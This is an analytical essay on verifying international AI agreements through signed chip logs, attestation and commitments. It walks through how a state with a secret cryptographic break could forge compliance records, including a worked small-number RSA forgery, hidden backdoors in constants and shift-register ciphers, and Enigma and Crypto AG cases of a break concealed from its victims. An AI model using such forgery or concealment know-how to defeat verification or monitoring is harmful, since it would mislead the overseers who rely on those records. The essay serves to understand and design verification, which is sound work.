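# Secret code-breaking advantages and the verification of international AI agreements

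## What cryptographic evidence proves, and what a secret break changes

An international agreement to limit the development of artificial intelligence would need verification, a way for each party to check that the others comply. Inspectors could do part of this by visiting data centres and counting chips, but much of what an agreement would restrict happens inside the chips, where inspectors cannot see it. Researchers have therefore proposed cryptographic evidence, meaning logs and records that mathematical methods protect against alteration or fabrication. No state has announced such a regime, so the case considered here is hypothetical.

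Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider rules such as a limit on the number of arithmetic operations any training run may use. They want verification to miss very little and to catch cheating before the cheat gains a meaningful advantage. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China would each check the other's compliance with a bilateral agreement. They assume that any cheating would have a well-resourced state behind it, which matters here because such states employ codebreakers.

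Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree to such a limit. Every AI chip in each country keeps a log of its work and signs the log with a secret key built into the chip. The two states exchange these logs, and each checks the other's signatures. State A's mathematicians have found a way to work out a chip's secret key from information that B also holds, and A has told nobody. A trains a model far above the limit. It then writes false logs showing that the chips spent that time on permitted work, signs them with the keys it has worked out, and sends them to B. B checks the signatures and finds them all valid. If B has only the records to go on, it will conclude that A complied, however closely it studies them.

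In this exchange, A is the prover, the party whose compliance is in question, and B is the verifier. In a mutual agreement, each state plays both roles. A's method is a secret break, meaning that it defeats a cryptographic scheme without the knowledge of those who rely on the scheme. The false logs are forgeries because they pass B's check even though the chips never signed them.

### What a verifier may conclude

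A digital signature is a number that the holder of a private key, which must stay secret, computes from a piece of data. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can be shared freely. According to *Digital Signatures*, an overview from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a valid signature is evidence that the claimed signer signed the data and that nobody has changed it since. The recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence of who signed.

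Checking the arithmetic is not enough to establish those conclusions. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) requires the verifier to have assurance of the signer's identity, the public key's mathematical validity, and the signer's possession of the private key at the time of signing. Without assurance of identity, anyone could generate a key pair, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States, an example the standard itself gives. The usual remedy is a certificate, a statement of whose key it is, signed by a trusted authority with its own key. All of this also assumes that nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key. Even then, a signature does not show that the data are true, since a chip with a faulty sensor will put a valid signature on a wrong reading.

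Most signature schemes sign a record's hash, a short fingerprint that a hash function computes from a record of any length. NIST requires the function to be one-way, so that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, and collision-resistant, so that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. Such pairs, called collisions, must exist because there are far more possible records than possible hashes, but signature schemes assume that finding one would take an infeasible amount of computing. If that assumption fails, someone who finds two records with the same hash can get a signature on one and attach it to the other, so the signature no longer proves which record was signed. For RSA, the scheme worked through below, the standard therefore rates a signature as no stronger than the weaker of its key and its hash function.

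The same function gives a hash commitment. *Commitment Schemes* (2010), a set of lecture slides on cryptology, describes the construction. To commit to a record *m*, the prover hands over its hash *c* = *h*(*m*). To open the commitment, the prover hands over *m*, and the verifier accepts if *h*(*m*) = *c*. According to the slides, the construction can also be used to check that stored files are unchanged. A state could hand over the hash of a training record today and the record only if an inspector asked for it next year. If the hashes match, the inspector may conclude that the state had that same record when it handed over the hash. If the record is short or predictable, the inspector could guess it and check the guess by hashing it, so practical schemes mix in a random string before hashing.

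A commitment fixes a record but doesn't show that the record is true, since a prover can commit to a false one. It also assumes that the prover can't find collisions, meaning different records with the same fingerprint, even though the prover chooses the record and can use all the time before the handover to prepare. A prover able to find suitable collisions could create a true training record for its own engineers and a false but presentable one for inspectors, both with the same fingerprint, and decide later which to show.

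An attestation is a digitally signed statement by a device about its identity, state or activity. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, describes how a device can build an attestation in layers. A program in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that starts the machine, and signs the measurement. The bootloader does the same for the core of the operating system. Nothing on the device measures the read-only program, so the verifier has to rely on someone's assurance that it is sound, typically the manufacturer's. Engineers call such a starting point a root of trust, meaning the key or component that all later checks assume is sound.

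A sound attestation lets the verifier conclude that a particular device was in a particular state when it signed. The verifier can prevent the device from reusing an old statement by first sending it an unpredictable number to include in the signed text. Attestation requires stronger assumptions than a plain signature, because the verifier must also trust the factory. According to the IETF document, attackers who compromise either the device's protected part or the process that installs its keys can forge evidence, and in many cases the device's own user or owner must not be able to extract those keys. In an AI agreement, the owner is the state under inspection. A signer ordinarily guards its private key because a forgery would hurt it, but here the chip signs, and the state that has physical possession of the chip has the most to gain from a forgery.

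The last tool is the zero-knowledge proof. ZKProof, an effort to standardise the technique, describes it as a way to convince a verifier that a mathematical statement is true while keeping the supporting data confidential. NIST describes a common variant in which the prover shows that it knows a secret consistent with something public. In principle, a state could use such a proof to show that the record behind a published fingerprint describes a training run below the limit, without revealing anything else about its model.

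The verifier's conclusions should depend on who might be cheating. *Zero-Knowledge (ZK)*, a set of online notes on cryptography, distinguishes strict proofs from "arguments", which guard against false statements only if the cheating prover has bounded computing power. That guarantee assumes no such prover can solve the underlying mathematical problem, but a state with a secret method can. Even a strict proof covers only the record behind the fingerprint, not whether that record matches what the chips did.

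### A forgery in small numbers

RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in 1977, is one of the three signature methods that NIST approves in its 2023 standard. A person can break it by hand if the numbers are small. The public key consists of a modulus *n*, which is the product of two secret primes, and an exponent *e*. In this example, *n* = 3233 and *e* = 17. To check a signature, B raises it to the 17th power, divides by 3233 and keeps the remainder. If the remainder equals the hash of the record, the signature is valid.

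State A has written a false log whose hash, in this miniature, is 2790. It needs a number whose 17th power leaves the remainder 2790. The chip could produce that number with its private exponent *d*, which A does not have. But A can factor the modulus:

3233 = 61 × 53

From the factors it computes (61 − 1) × (53 − 1) = 3120 and looks for a *d* such that 17 × *d* leaves the remainder 1 on division by 3120. The answer is 2753, because 17 × 2753 = 46,801 = 15 × 3120 + 1. A now has a working private key, and it signs:

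2790^2753 mod 3233 = 65

B receives the false log with the signature 65 and makes its check by repeated squaring, keeping only remainders. The square of 65 leaves 992, the fourth power 1232, the eighth 1547 and the sixteenth 789. One more multiplication by 65 gives 51,285, which leaves 2790:

65^17 mod 3233 = 2790

The signature is valid. Had A merely guessed, and sent 66, the check would have given 524 and B would have rejected the log.

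The chip would also have produced 65 if it had signed the same log itself. In this plain form of RSA, each hash has only one valid signature, so no test could tell a forged signature from a genuine one. Versions used in practice add padding to the hash, and some also add random data, which allows one record to have many valid signatures. Someone who holds *d* can still forge a signature by following the same steps as the chip.

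Real keys are far larger. NIST requires a modulus of at least 2048 bits, or 617 decimal digits. The largest such number publicly factored by 2020 had 250 digits, and factoring it took many machines the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core. No published method comes close to factoring a well-made 2048-bit modulus on an ordinary computer, but nobody has proved that a fast method does not exist. RSA is considered secure because a great many capable people have failed to find one, and the public record covers only those who would have published. A large quantum computer could factor such a modulus using a method that has been public since 1994. For that reason, the US government approved two further signature standards in August 2024, based on other mathematical problems.

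### Four ways to defeat a scheme

Factoring *n* is a mathematical break, meaning that it defeats the scheme as published using only public information. A does the work on its own computers and never touches the chip, so B could later seize the chip, take it apart and find no trace of the break. The seals would be intact, the software unaltered and the private key still where the factory put it.

Every device that uses the scheme shares the weakness, so A could forge logs for more than one chip. How many depends on how long each key takes to break. A method that takes a month of computing per key would let A forge logs for a handful of chips, while one that takes a second would cover a country's whole stock. A might also break the key of the authority that issues the certificates, which would let it create its own keys and certify them as belonging to any chip. A could also use the method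 on B's keys to forge logs that show B in violation, then present them to third parties.

A backdoor is a weakness that somebody deliberately put in a scheme or product. It can affect as many devices as a mathematical break, but because somebody put it there, people know about it and examiners can look for it in the published constants, code or circuit. What they find may still look harmless. For example, the Pedersen commitment, an alternative to the hash commitment, uses two public numbers *g* and *h*, and commits to a record *m* by publishing *g*^*m* × *h*^*r*, where *r* is random. This is safe as long as nobody knows the exponent *x* for which *h* = *g*^*x*. A prover who picked *x* first and computed *h* from it can open the commitment as any other record *m*′, by choosing *r*′ so that *m*′ + *xr*′ = *m* + *xr*. To everyone else, *h* looks like any other number. Designers therefore prefer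 constants generated by a public, repeatable procedure.

A thief can copy a secret key even when the mathematics and the product are both sound. The copy may come from the factory, where keys generated outside the device must exist unencrypted at some point, or from the chip itself. NIST warns that devices can leak key material through side channels, such as the power they draw, even if the algorithm is unbroken. Scher and Thiergart regard key extraction as the main security problem for chips that report their own location, because whoever extracts the private key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. A theft usually compromises one device at a time, unless the thief gets a manufacturer's key, and it may leave evidence such as a damaged package or a bribed employee. A verifier that learns of the theft can cancel that key and keep using the scheme.

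A software fault is an error in the code that generates keys or that creates or checks signatures. NIST cautions that conforming to a standard does not make a particular implementation secure. If a batch of chips generates random numbers badly, two of them may produce RSA keys that share a prime, and anyone can then quickly factor both public moduli by computing their greatest common divisor. Other faults cause verification software to accept malformed signatures that it should reject. A fault is present wherever the code is used, but reviewers can find it in the code and an update can usually fix it. The same error introduced deliberately is a backdoor, and it may be impossible to tell whether it was deliberate.

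### Reading and forging

Cryptography can keep messages secret and show that they are genuine, and a break can defeat either function. With RSA, factoring the modulus defeats both, because it reveals the private exponent, which some systems use to sign and others use to decrypt. Most of the famous precedents involve reading secret messages, as when British codebreakers read German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine in the Second World War. For AI agreements the main concern is forgery, so those precedents apply only in part.

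Forgery depends more on timing than eavesdropping does. An eavesdropper can store encrypted messages for years and read them when a break arrives, but a forger needs the break while the verifier still accepts records under the old scheme. If A finds its method only after B has moved to another scheme, A can cast doubt on old logs but cannot get B to accept false ones retroactively. A forger must also invent weeks of plausible activity for thousands of chips, whereas an eavesdropper only reads what was sent. The invented activity has to agree with the electricity bill, what inspectors saw and the logs A sent earlier.

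Reading and forging also carry different risks of exposure. The reader doesn't have to send the victim anything, and gives itself away mainly by acting on what it has learned. The forger's false records stay in the rival's archive. Their signatures will remain valid, but a defector or a satellite photograph could contradict their contents ten years later, and B would then hold a signed log of work that the chips never did.

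## Enigma and Ultra, 1939 to 1974: using a break without revealing it

Enigma was the main cipher machine of the German armed forces in the Second World War. Polish codebreakers had broken it before the war began, and British and American codebreakers read much of its traffic until the war ended. The Germans kept using it the whole time. The British government admitted the break only in 1974. The case shows that the holder of a secret break can use it for years, and that the victim can investigate several times and still trust the broken system.

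### The machine and its weaknesses

Enigma looked like a typewriter with a lamp for each letter. When the operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard, which swapped some letters in pairs, and then through three wired wheels called rotors. A reflector sent the current back through the rotors and plugboard by a different path to light the lamp of the enciphered letter. At least one rotor turned with every keystroke, so typing the same letter twice usually gave two different results. A recipient whose machine had the same settings typed in the enciphered text and read the message from the lamps.

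In the army's wartime version, the operator fitted three rotors from a set of five, which allowed 60 arrangements. The rotors had 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 starting positions, and ten plugboard cables could pair the letters in about 151 trillion ways. Multiplying these numbers gives about 1.6 × 10^20 settings. A. Ray Miller, who calculated the possible settings in a paper for the US National Security Agency (NSA), says the Germans trusted the machine because of such numbers.

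A codebreaker did not have to search all of those settings. The plugboard accounts for almost all of them, and in the 1930s the Poles found a way around it. The mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out the rotor wiring in late 1932 from intercepted messages and from German key documents that a spy had supplied. He and his colleagues then exploited a German rule that required operators to choose a three-letter setting for each message and encipher it twice at the start, to guard against garbled reception. The first and fourth letters of every message therefore stood for the same hidden letter.

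With enough messages from one day, the Poles could tabulate which fourth letter went with each first letter. The letters in such a table form closed loops. For example, A might lead to F, F to Q, and Q back to A. Changing the plugboard changes which letters are in a loop but not how many, so the loop lengths depend only on the rotors. The machine had only three rotors at the time, which allowed 6 × 17,576 = 105,456 combinations of rotor order and starting position, and the Poles catalogued them on cards.

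In 1939 the Poles passed their methods for breaking Enigma to Britain and France. In 1940 the Germans stopped enciphering each message setting twice, and the codebreakers at Bletchley Park in Britain came to depend on "cribs", guesses at the wording of a message. Electromechanical machines called bombes tested a crib against the possible rotor positions and rejected those that led to a contradiction. German habits supplied many of the cribs. According to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*, the German services sometimes repeated whole messages word for word under different keys, so a message that Bletchley had read on one network gave the text of another. Weather reports helped in the same way. According to *German Naval Ciphers*, a manual of October 1944 now in the US National Archives, Enigma would have been unbreakable if used properly.

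The break was never complete. Ratcliff cites a report from mid-November 1944 in which Bletchley claimed to read 77 percent of air force traffic but only 18 percent of army traffic. Some keys took hours to solve and others took months.

### Hiding the source

Commanders had to act on the decrypts to benefit from them, but any action could show the Germans how much the Allies knew. Theorists have since modelled this trade-off formally. The British first restricted distribution, sending the intelligence to military commands under the code name Ultra and attaching special units to field headquarters to control who saw it. Bletchley often attributed the intelligence to "Boniface", an invented agent in German command offices, so that anyone who came across a report would think it came from a spy. According to Ratcliff, commanders could use Ultra only if they had a second source as a cover story,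 such as a prisoner's interrogation or direction finding, which locates a transmitter by taking bearings on its radio signal.

At sea, aircraft often provided the second source, because a sighting gave the Germans an explanation for the attack that followed. Joseph A. Meyer writes in *Der Fall WICHER*, an NSA article that was secret until 2007, that the Allies used aircraft to make sightings before they attacked U-boats, and that they also covered their attacks on Rommel's supplies for North Africa fairly well.

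Other uses were less conspicuous. In October 1941 all 15 Allied convoys evaded the U-boats' patrol lines, according to a digest of the historian Timothy Mulligan's research published by the Naval Submarine League, an American association. A convoy that changes course needs no cover story, although a long run of empty patrols is a clue. Bletchley also kept a large index for connecting scraps from different messages. Ratcliff gives the example of the ship *Schorndorf*, whose signals the codebreakers had not solved. They found it through orders to two U-boats that were to support it, and the Allies sank it.

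Ultra's cover was weakest when U-boats met in remote waters to refuel, because few ordinary intelligence sources could explain how the Allies had found them. Meyer reports that the Germans reviewed these meetings and found that Allied forces had appeared at every one over several days in early August 1943. In March 1944 the Allies sank a submarine and the tanker *Brake* at a rendezvous in the Indian Ocean without arranging a cover story, and some Allied officers feared that this had revealed the secret. The German navy introduced special settings for each U-boat, but it accepted direction finding as the explanation and kept using Enigma.

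### The Coventry claim

According to a well-known story, Winston Churchill let German bombers destroy Coventry on the night of 14 November 1940 rather than reveal that Britain was reading Enigma. McIver (2002), in *Myth*, traces the story to three books from the 1970s whose accounts conflict. F. W. Winterbotham, who had supervised the distribution of Ultra, wrote from memory that at 3 p.m. on the day of the raid a decrypt named Coventry, and that he telephoned Downing Street. Anthony Cave Brown claimed that Churchill had two days' warning. In William Stevenson's version, an intelligence chief advised Churchill to let the city burn.

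The Air Ministry's files give a different account. A decrypt of 11 November referred to a large operation called "Moonlight Sonata" with four targets. Analysts compared it with a captured map and concluded that the targets were in southern England, particularly London. Another decrypt, early on 12 November, named Coventry, Birmingham and Wolverhampton, but it did not mention Moonlight Sonata and nobody connected the two. R. V. Jones, an Air Ministry scientist who received the same decrypts as Winterbotham, said that the 3 p.m. message did not exist. Churchill was leaving for the country that afternoon when he read the latest signals in his car. He turned back because he expected the raid on London, and waited for it on the Air Ministry roof.

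McIver's article appeared in a journal for Churchill's admirers, and The Churchill Centre (2013), which calls the claim "verifiable bunk", has an interest in protecting his reputation. But the case against the claim also rests on government files and the accounts of people who were there, and McIver lists four historians, including Norman Longmate and David Stafford, who had rejected it. The Week's *History detective* also rejects it, even though its author had heard the story from people at the top of the intelligence establishment. Coventry therefore doesn't show how much a government will sacrifice to protect a break. The British did take care to hide the break, though. John Colville, one of Churchill's private secretaries, wrote that everyone who handled the decrypts knew not to arouse German suspicion "for the sake of ephemeral advantages".

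### How the Germans cleared Enigma

German investigators had evidence of the Polish break within months of the invasion of Poland. Meyer reports that they found decrypted German messages, a codebreaking section with extraordinary security, and unusually large salaries for two mathematics students. Captured Poles said that they had broken Enigma but could not say how, because the officers in custody had not done the mathematics. The Germans either never caught or never questioned the young mathematicians who had.

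The investigators nevertheless identified the right weakness, the double encipherment of the message setting. They reasoned that exploiting it would take either a special machine or a long run on punch-card equipment, and they doubted that the Poles had managed "so great a task". They changed the procedure, raised the number of plugboard cables from six to ten, and investigated no further. In 1943 or 1944 two Polish officers in a prison camp volunteered that Poland had read Enigma for years before the war. The German cryptanalyst who questioned them did not bother to ask for details of the method, and he and his colleagues concluded that the break no longer worked.

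The German navy had more recent clues. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, noticed in 1941 that convoys were avoiding his patrol lines. In late September a British submarine surprised two of his boats at a refuelling point in the Cape Verde Islands, and he told the Naval War Staff that the cause was either a broken cipher or treason. The staff reported in October after weighing four cases, which the Naval Submarine League's digest sets out.

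| What the navy had noticed | How the staff explained it |
|---|---|
| A British message of 6 September showed U-boats in southern waters while they were still on their way there. | The boats had radioed their positions west of Spain, and one had sunk a tanker on the way. |
| A British submarine appeared at the remote refuelling point on 27 September. | One submarine was too few for a trap, so it was probably checking likely supply points. |
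| Britain had captured a supply ship and the submarine U-570, perhaps with an Enigma machine. | The crews had had time to destroy the most important code books, and the keys changed daily. |
| British shipping orders of 17 September seemed to reflect knowledge of U-boat patrols. | Sightings, air reconnaissance, direction finding and good staff work could account for them. |

None of these explanations was foolish. The staff even noticed that one of the U-boats had named the refuelling bay in an enciphered message, but they still judged the cipher secure. That month, the British were reading U-boat messages about 26 hours after transmission.

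A calculation with invented numbers shows the danger of explaining each incident separately. Suppose an investigator begins with odds of 1 to 100 that the enemy is reading the cipher, and that each incident is three times as likely if the enemy is reading it. One incident raises the odds to 3 to 100, or about 3 percent, so an innocent explanation is still much more likely. Four incidents raise them to 81 to 100, or about 45 percent. This holds only if the incidents are independent, and excellent direction finding might have accounted for several of them. But the navy could have tested that possibility by using Enigma to announce a false rendezvous in an empty part of the ocean, where there was no transmitter to locate, and watching whether a British warship came.

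Dönitz remained uneasy. In a war diary entry published by the U-boat Archive, apparently from late 1941, he wrote that "coincidence cannot always be on one side". He considered whether his own side had disclosed the U-boats' dispositions, but dismissed the idea because so few people knew them. The October report, however, had treated betrayal as a serious possibility because too many people had access to the ciphers. Together, the two documents contained good reasons to doubt both comfortable explanations, coincidence and betrayal.

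The German navy failed to discover the break partly because of who investigated its ciphers and how. The organisation list in OP-20-G's *Battle of the Atlantic Volume III* shows that the communications service that ran the ciphers also judged their security. Ratcliff, in *Search for Security*, finds that the naval investigators used flawed methods and attributed their leaks to Allied agents and, above all, to superior Allied radar and location technology. According to the US Army Security Agency's *Notes on German High Level Cryptography and Cryptanalysis* (1946), German security studies were purely theoretical, and the analysts never worked with real traffic or made the large practical effort needed to attack their own machine. A naval report of July 1944 accepted that a machine could in principle break Enigma, but added that the question did not seem important enough to justify building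 one. The navy thus declined to test Enigma this way because it already doubted that the attack would work.

Secrecy among the German services made matters worse. The army kept the captured Polish documents from the armed forces' cipher experts, and the navy apparently never learned of the Polish affair. In August 1943 German military intelligence passed on a warning from an agent in the US Navy Department that the Allies were reading U-boat orders. According to Chris Intel Corner (2014), a blog on wartime codebreaking, the naval security department called continuous reading out of the question but did change the settings. Meyer notes that the armed forces' cipher experts did not know of the warning.

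Historians disagree about how much the Germans suspected. The Army Security Agency, which relied heavily on interrogations, concluded in 1946 that Germany never became aware of the break. Meyer points instead to what the Germans did. In late 1942 the air force's chief signal officer rated Enigma only 80 percent secure and banned sending operational orders by radio. Elsewhere, commanders moved important messages to telephone lines, couriers and a different cipher machine, which the Allies were also reading. In 1944 a young naval lieutenant, Hans-Joachim Frowein, showed how ordinary punch-card machines could recover a key from a short crib. The navy decorated him and ordered new rotors, but too late to matter. Meyer's evidence convincingly shows that many officers distrusted Enigma. But most feared traitors and captured keys, so they changed keys and restricted access, which did little against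 a break of the machine itself.

The Allies were also slow to recognise a broken cipher. German codebreakers were reading the convoy cipher, Naval Cipher No. 3. *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a US Navy history, discusses the difficulty of proving this and the delay in reacting. The Allies demonstrated the compromise in May 1943 and replaced the cipher in June. Their inquiry was easier because they could read U-boat messages that cited German codebreakers as a source. The Germans never had evidence of that kind, because they could not read the high-grade Allied systems that carried Ultra.

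### The fourth rotor

In February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats switched from a three-rotor Enigma to a four-rotor one. The extra rotor multiplied the number of starting positions by 26, and Bletchley Park could not read the U-boats' cipher, which the Germans called Triton, again until December. It could read the cipher with little interruption only from late March 1943. It could still read other naval traffic, such as messages in the key for German home waters.

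The navy had planned the change to Triton before its investigators cleared Enigma in October 1941. The capture of U-570 made the change more urgent, but the staff still believed that the old cipher was sound. The change shut the British out for about ten months. Whoever secretly breaks a cipher cannot count on keeping access, even if its users suspect nothing. Users can protect themselves by replacing their systems on a schedule, without waiting for proof of a compromise.

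The Germans did not repeat this success. When Dönitz again suspected the ciphers in early 1943, the navy had no new system ready. The engineers had a rotor with adjustable notches, which made the rotors' movement much harder to predict. The Army Security Agency thought that installing this rotor in quantity would probably have ended Allied reading of Enigma after 1942. According to Meyer, it was ready for production in February 1943, but the authorities put off a decision because they still considered Enigma secure. They later ordered 12,000, which were nearing completion when the war ended.

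### Disclosure in 1974

The secret lasted for nearly thirty years after the war. At the Nuremberg trial Dönitz blamed his losses on Allied aircraft with radar, and the Army Security Agency noted in May 1946 that the Allies were still concealing the real cause. When a Polish book reported the prewar break in 1967, former German officers dismissed it as wishful thinking. Heinz Bonatz, who had headed the German navy's codebreaking service, wrote in 1970 that the Allies could not have read Enigma regularly. He argued that they would never have kept quiet about such a triumph, and said Allied specialists had assured him after the war that the naval machine was secure.

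The French officer Gustave Bertrand, who had worked with the Poles, published his account in 1973. Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* followed in 1974, revealing the secret and starting the Coventry story. Ratcliff describes how the book completely reversed the German position. Thousands of people had worked on the decrypts, so the long silence is good evidence that a state can keep a break secret even when many people know of it.

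One explanation offered for the silence is that Britain let other governments use Enigma-type machines after the war so that it could read their messages. The motive is plausible, but the claim should count as unconfirmed without a record of machines supplied to a named government or decrypts of that government's messages. Meyer mentions only that West Germany did not bring Enigma back into service and that its Foreign Office adopted a more secure machine, which does not show what other countries used.

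### What carries over to an agreement

The codebreakers behind Ultra forged no evidence, and the Germans' clues that their codes had been broken came from what Allied forces did with the decrypts, such as sinking submarines. A state that accepted false chip logs would have no such losses to alert it, and it might see very few mismatches between the logs and its other evidence. An inspector could also explain a mismatch away, blaming a faulty electricity meter as readily as the German navy blamed radar for its lost submarines.

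The break also took place during a war, when Germany expected Britain to try to read its messages and no agreement prohibited it. If the Germans had discovered the break, they could have changed machines without accusing anyone or proving anything. A state that suspected forgery under an AI agreement would have to decide whether to make an accusation that could end the agreement, possibly on evidence as ambiguous as that of October 1941. But it might also have the right to demand an inspection, which Dönitz never had.

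## Crypto AG, 1951 to 2020: a trusted neutral supplier controlled by two intelligence services

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments and armed forces. From June 1970, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), secretly owned it. They could put weaknesses into a machine before selling it, whereas Bletchley Park had to look for weaknesses in a machine that Germany had already built.

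Most of the evidence comes from the two services. After 2000 the CIA wrote a secret history of the operation with help from BND representatives, and the BND later added its own papers. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF obtained these documents and reported on them in February 2020. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, named after the operation's code name, draws on the same documents, and its authors advised the journalists on technical matters. The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel) also analysed the CIA history. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), accepts the history as authentic but finds some of its details about Switzerland wrong. The figures in the history also call for some caution, because the CIA was describing its own success.

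### From an understanding to ownership

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish inventor, made a fortune when the US Army adopted one of his cipher machines in the Second World War. He later moved his business to Zug in Switzerland, where Crypto AG opened in 1952. Most countries used Hagelin machines, and American codebreakers could read the messages encrypted on them. His next model, the CX-52, threatened to end that access. William Friedman, a leading US government cryptologist and a friend of Hagelin's, proposed that the United States pay Hagelin to sell most countries only "readable" machines, meaning ones the Americans could break.

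Crypto Museum dates this arrangement to 1951, while Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, in *Operation Rubicon*, date it to 1953. The later date seems safer for an agreement between two sides, because US officials rejected Friedman's proposals in 1950 and 1951, although Hagelin behaved as if they had accepted. The NSA's first director authorised the 1953 talks. Nobody put the terms in writing. According to Dobson's own 2020 article, whose main title is also *Operation Rubicon*, Hagelin agreed to sell inferior machines to third countries and to offer the United States first refusal if he sold the company.

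The understanding was hard to enforce. In 1957, with unsold stock piling up, Hagelin quietly sold 347 CX machines to countries on the forbidden list. In November 1960 the CIA replaced the understanding with a written licence, under which it paid him $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant. The NSA and CIA later agreed to rewrite the manuals to give different customers different instructions for using the machines securely, so a customer could weaken a sound machine by following its manual.

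French and German intelligence offered to buy Crypto AG in 1967. The Americans wanted to keep the French out, and on 4 June 1970 the BND bought the company for 25 million Swiss francs, which Crypto Museum puts at about $7 million. A memorandum of 12 June gave the CIA half. The two agencies hid their ownership by holding bearer shares, which belong to whoever has the certificates, through a Liechtenstein law firm and a German trustee that did not know about the CIA. The electronics company Siemens agreed to pose as the owner if anyone asked. A few Crypto AG executives knew who owned the company, but most of the staff did not.

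### How a readable machine could look sound

A cipher machine like the CX-52 produces a long stream of key characters and adds them to the message. The recipient's machine, with the same settings, produces the same stream and subtracts it. The message is safe only while nobody else can predict the stream. Some settings of the CX-52 made the stream repeat after a short cycle, which codebreakers could exploit. In about 1965, Peter Jenks of the NSA lengthened the cycle by using a wheel motion that looked random but that he could predict. Crypto AG advertised the result as a more secure model, and customers ordered it in large numbers.

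Jenks saw that the same idea would work in electronic machines, which generated their key stream with shift registers. A shift register holds a row of bits. At each step it puts out the leftmost bit, moves the others one place left and fills the gap on the right with the sum of certain bits, counting 1 + 1 as 0. Take a miniature register of four bits that fills the gap with the sum of its two leftmost bits. Starting from 1000, it produces this stream and then repeats it:

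100010011010111

The stream has eight ones and seven zeros and looks much like a series of coin tosses. But anyone who knows the rule and four consecutive bits can compute the rest. After 1001, for example, the next bits must be 1, 0 and 1. A codebreaker can subtract a crib, the guessed wording, from the enciphered text to get the first few bits.

Longer registers and more complicated rules make this harder, but they also give the designer more places to hide a weakness. Suppose a machine has three registers of 20 bits each. The customer counts 2^60 starting positions, about 10^18, which is far too many to search. At each step, the machine takes one bit from each register and outputs the majority value. Ones and zeros remain equally common, but the output matches each register's bit three-quarters of the time. A wrong guess at a register's starting position produces bits that match the output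 only about half the time. With a few hundred bits of key stream, a codebreaker can therefore test each register separately, in about 3 × 2^20 trials, or roughly three million.

Crypto Museum describes the real backdoors similarly, as weakened algorithms that an informed party could break with enough computing power. One journalist claimed in 1998 that the machines sent the secret key along with the message. According to Crypto Museum, this was true of only one device, a voice encryptor called the CSE-280. An examiner looking for a hidden key in the other machines' transmissions would have found none.

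The HC-500 series shows how narrow the margin could be between a cipher that only the intelligence services could break and one that others could break too. NSA mathematicians wrote its algorithm and expected it to last at least 20 years. In February 1979, less than two years after the launch, Jürg Spörndli, a Crypto AG engineer who did not know who owned the company, found that 100 characters of known text were enough to break it. The NSA designed a replacement on three memory chips that withstood his attack. The NSA and its German counterpart could still break the new version, but with considerably more work.

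The company's engineers were a recurring problem for its owners. Mengia Caflisch, hired in 1978, designed a data encryptor that the NSA could not break. By the time the NSA had a weaker chip ready, production was too far along to stop, and the company shipped 50 secure units to banks. Peter Frutiger, the head of development, gave Syria a secure replacement for a rigged voice encryptor, and the chief executive dismissed him in 1977. Frutiger gave a different account in a 2020 interview, saying he had knowingly worked with the CIA and NSA and left for reasons of conscience.

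### How much the services could read

Crypto Museum gives these figures for the NSA's success:

| Traffic | Share the NSA could read |
|---|---|
| All enciphered messages it intercepted, 1977 | About 57 percent, against an estimated 29 percent or less without the operation |
| Older mechanical Hagelin machines, about 1980 | 82 percent |
| CX-52, about 1980 | 50 percent |
| Electronic machines whose design the services had influenced, about 1980 | 96 percent |
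| Iranian messages, 1988 | 80 to 90 percent, or 19,000 messages |

The Iranian figures imply a total of about 21,000 to 24,000 messages. Crypto Museum calls this Iran's total traffic, but the NSA could count only what it intercepted, so the share of everything Iran sent may have been lower.

Estimates of the number of customer countries range from over sixty, according to Dobson and colleagues, to more than 120, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* The lower figure is close to the 62 states that Crypto Museum lists as targets named in the leaked documents, although the museum adds that the real list is probably longer. The higher figure could include every country that ever bought a machine, even those that received secure ones. If so, the lower figure is better evidence of how many states the services spied on, while the higher one better reflects how widely governments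 trusted the company.

Being an ally gave a customer little protection. The owners initially agreed that all NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland could buy secure machines, but the NSA kept removing countries from that list, including Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey. The BND objected to selling allies machines whose messages the agencies could read. According to Dobson, only Germany, Sweden and Switzerland were immune.

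The secret also spread beyond its owners. Crypto Museum lists Britain, Denmark, France, Israel, the Netherlands and Sweden among the countries that could read messages encrypted by the machines, although Dobson and colleagues write that only American and German intelligence could. During the Falklands War of 1982, the NSA refused to help Britain read Argentine messages, and the Dutch navy supplied the method instead. An outsider went further with Dual_EC_DRBG, a later American standard with a suspected backdoor, and took over the weakness itself.

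### Why customers stayed

Several customers found real weaknesses in their machines. Italy and Egypt had found one in the H-460, the company's first electronic machine, by 1976. Yugoslav codebreakers showed visiting staff how to break another device in 1978, and the Argentine navy found the flaw in the HC-500 machines in June 1979. These customers had much better evidence than the German navy had in 1941, but they took it to the supplier and asked for a repair. The company sent an improved version, as an honest manufacturer would after a design error, and the NSA could usually read messages encrypted with that version too.

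From about 1980, Kjell-Ove Widman handled these conversations. He was a Swedish mathematician whom the services had recruited as the company's scientific adviser. After the Falklands War, Argentina learned that the British and Americans had been reading its messages. Widman said that they must have broken an old analogue voice scrambler and that the digital HC-500 machines were safe. Argentina accepted this and kept buying. Egypt complained repeatedly, but Widman noticed that its experts were criticising features that had nothing to do with security. Egypt eventually switched to an Austrian supplier, Mils Electronic, which the BND also controlled.

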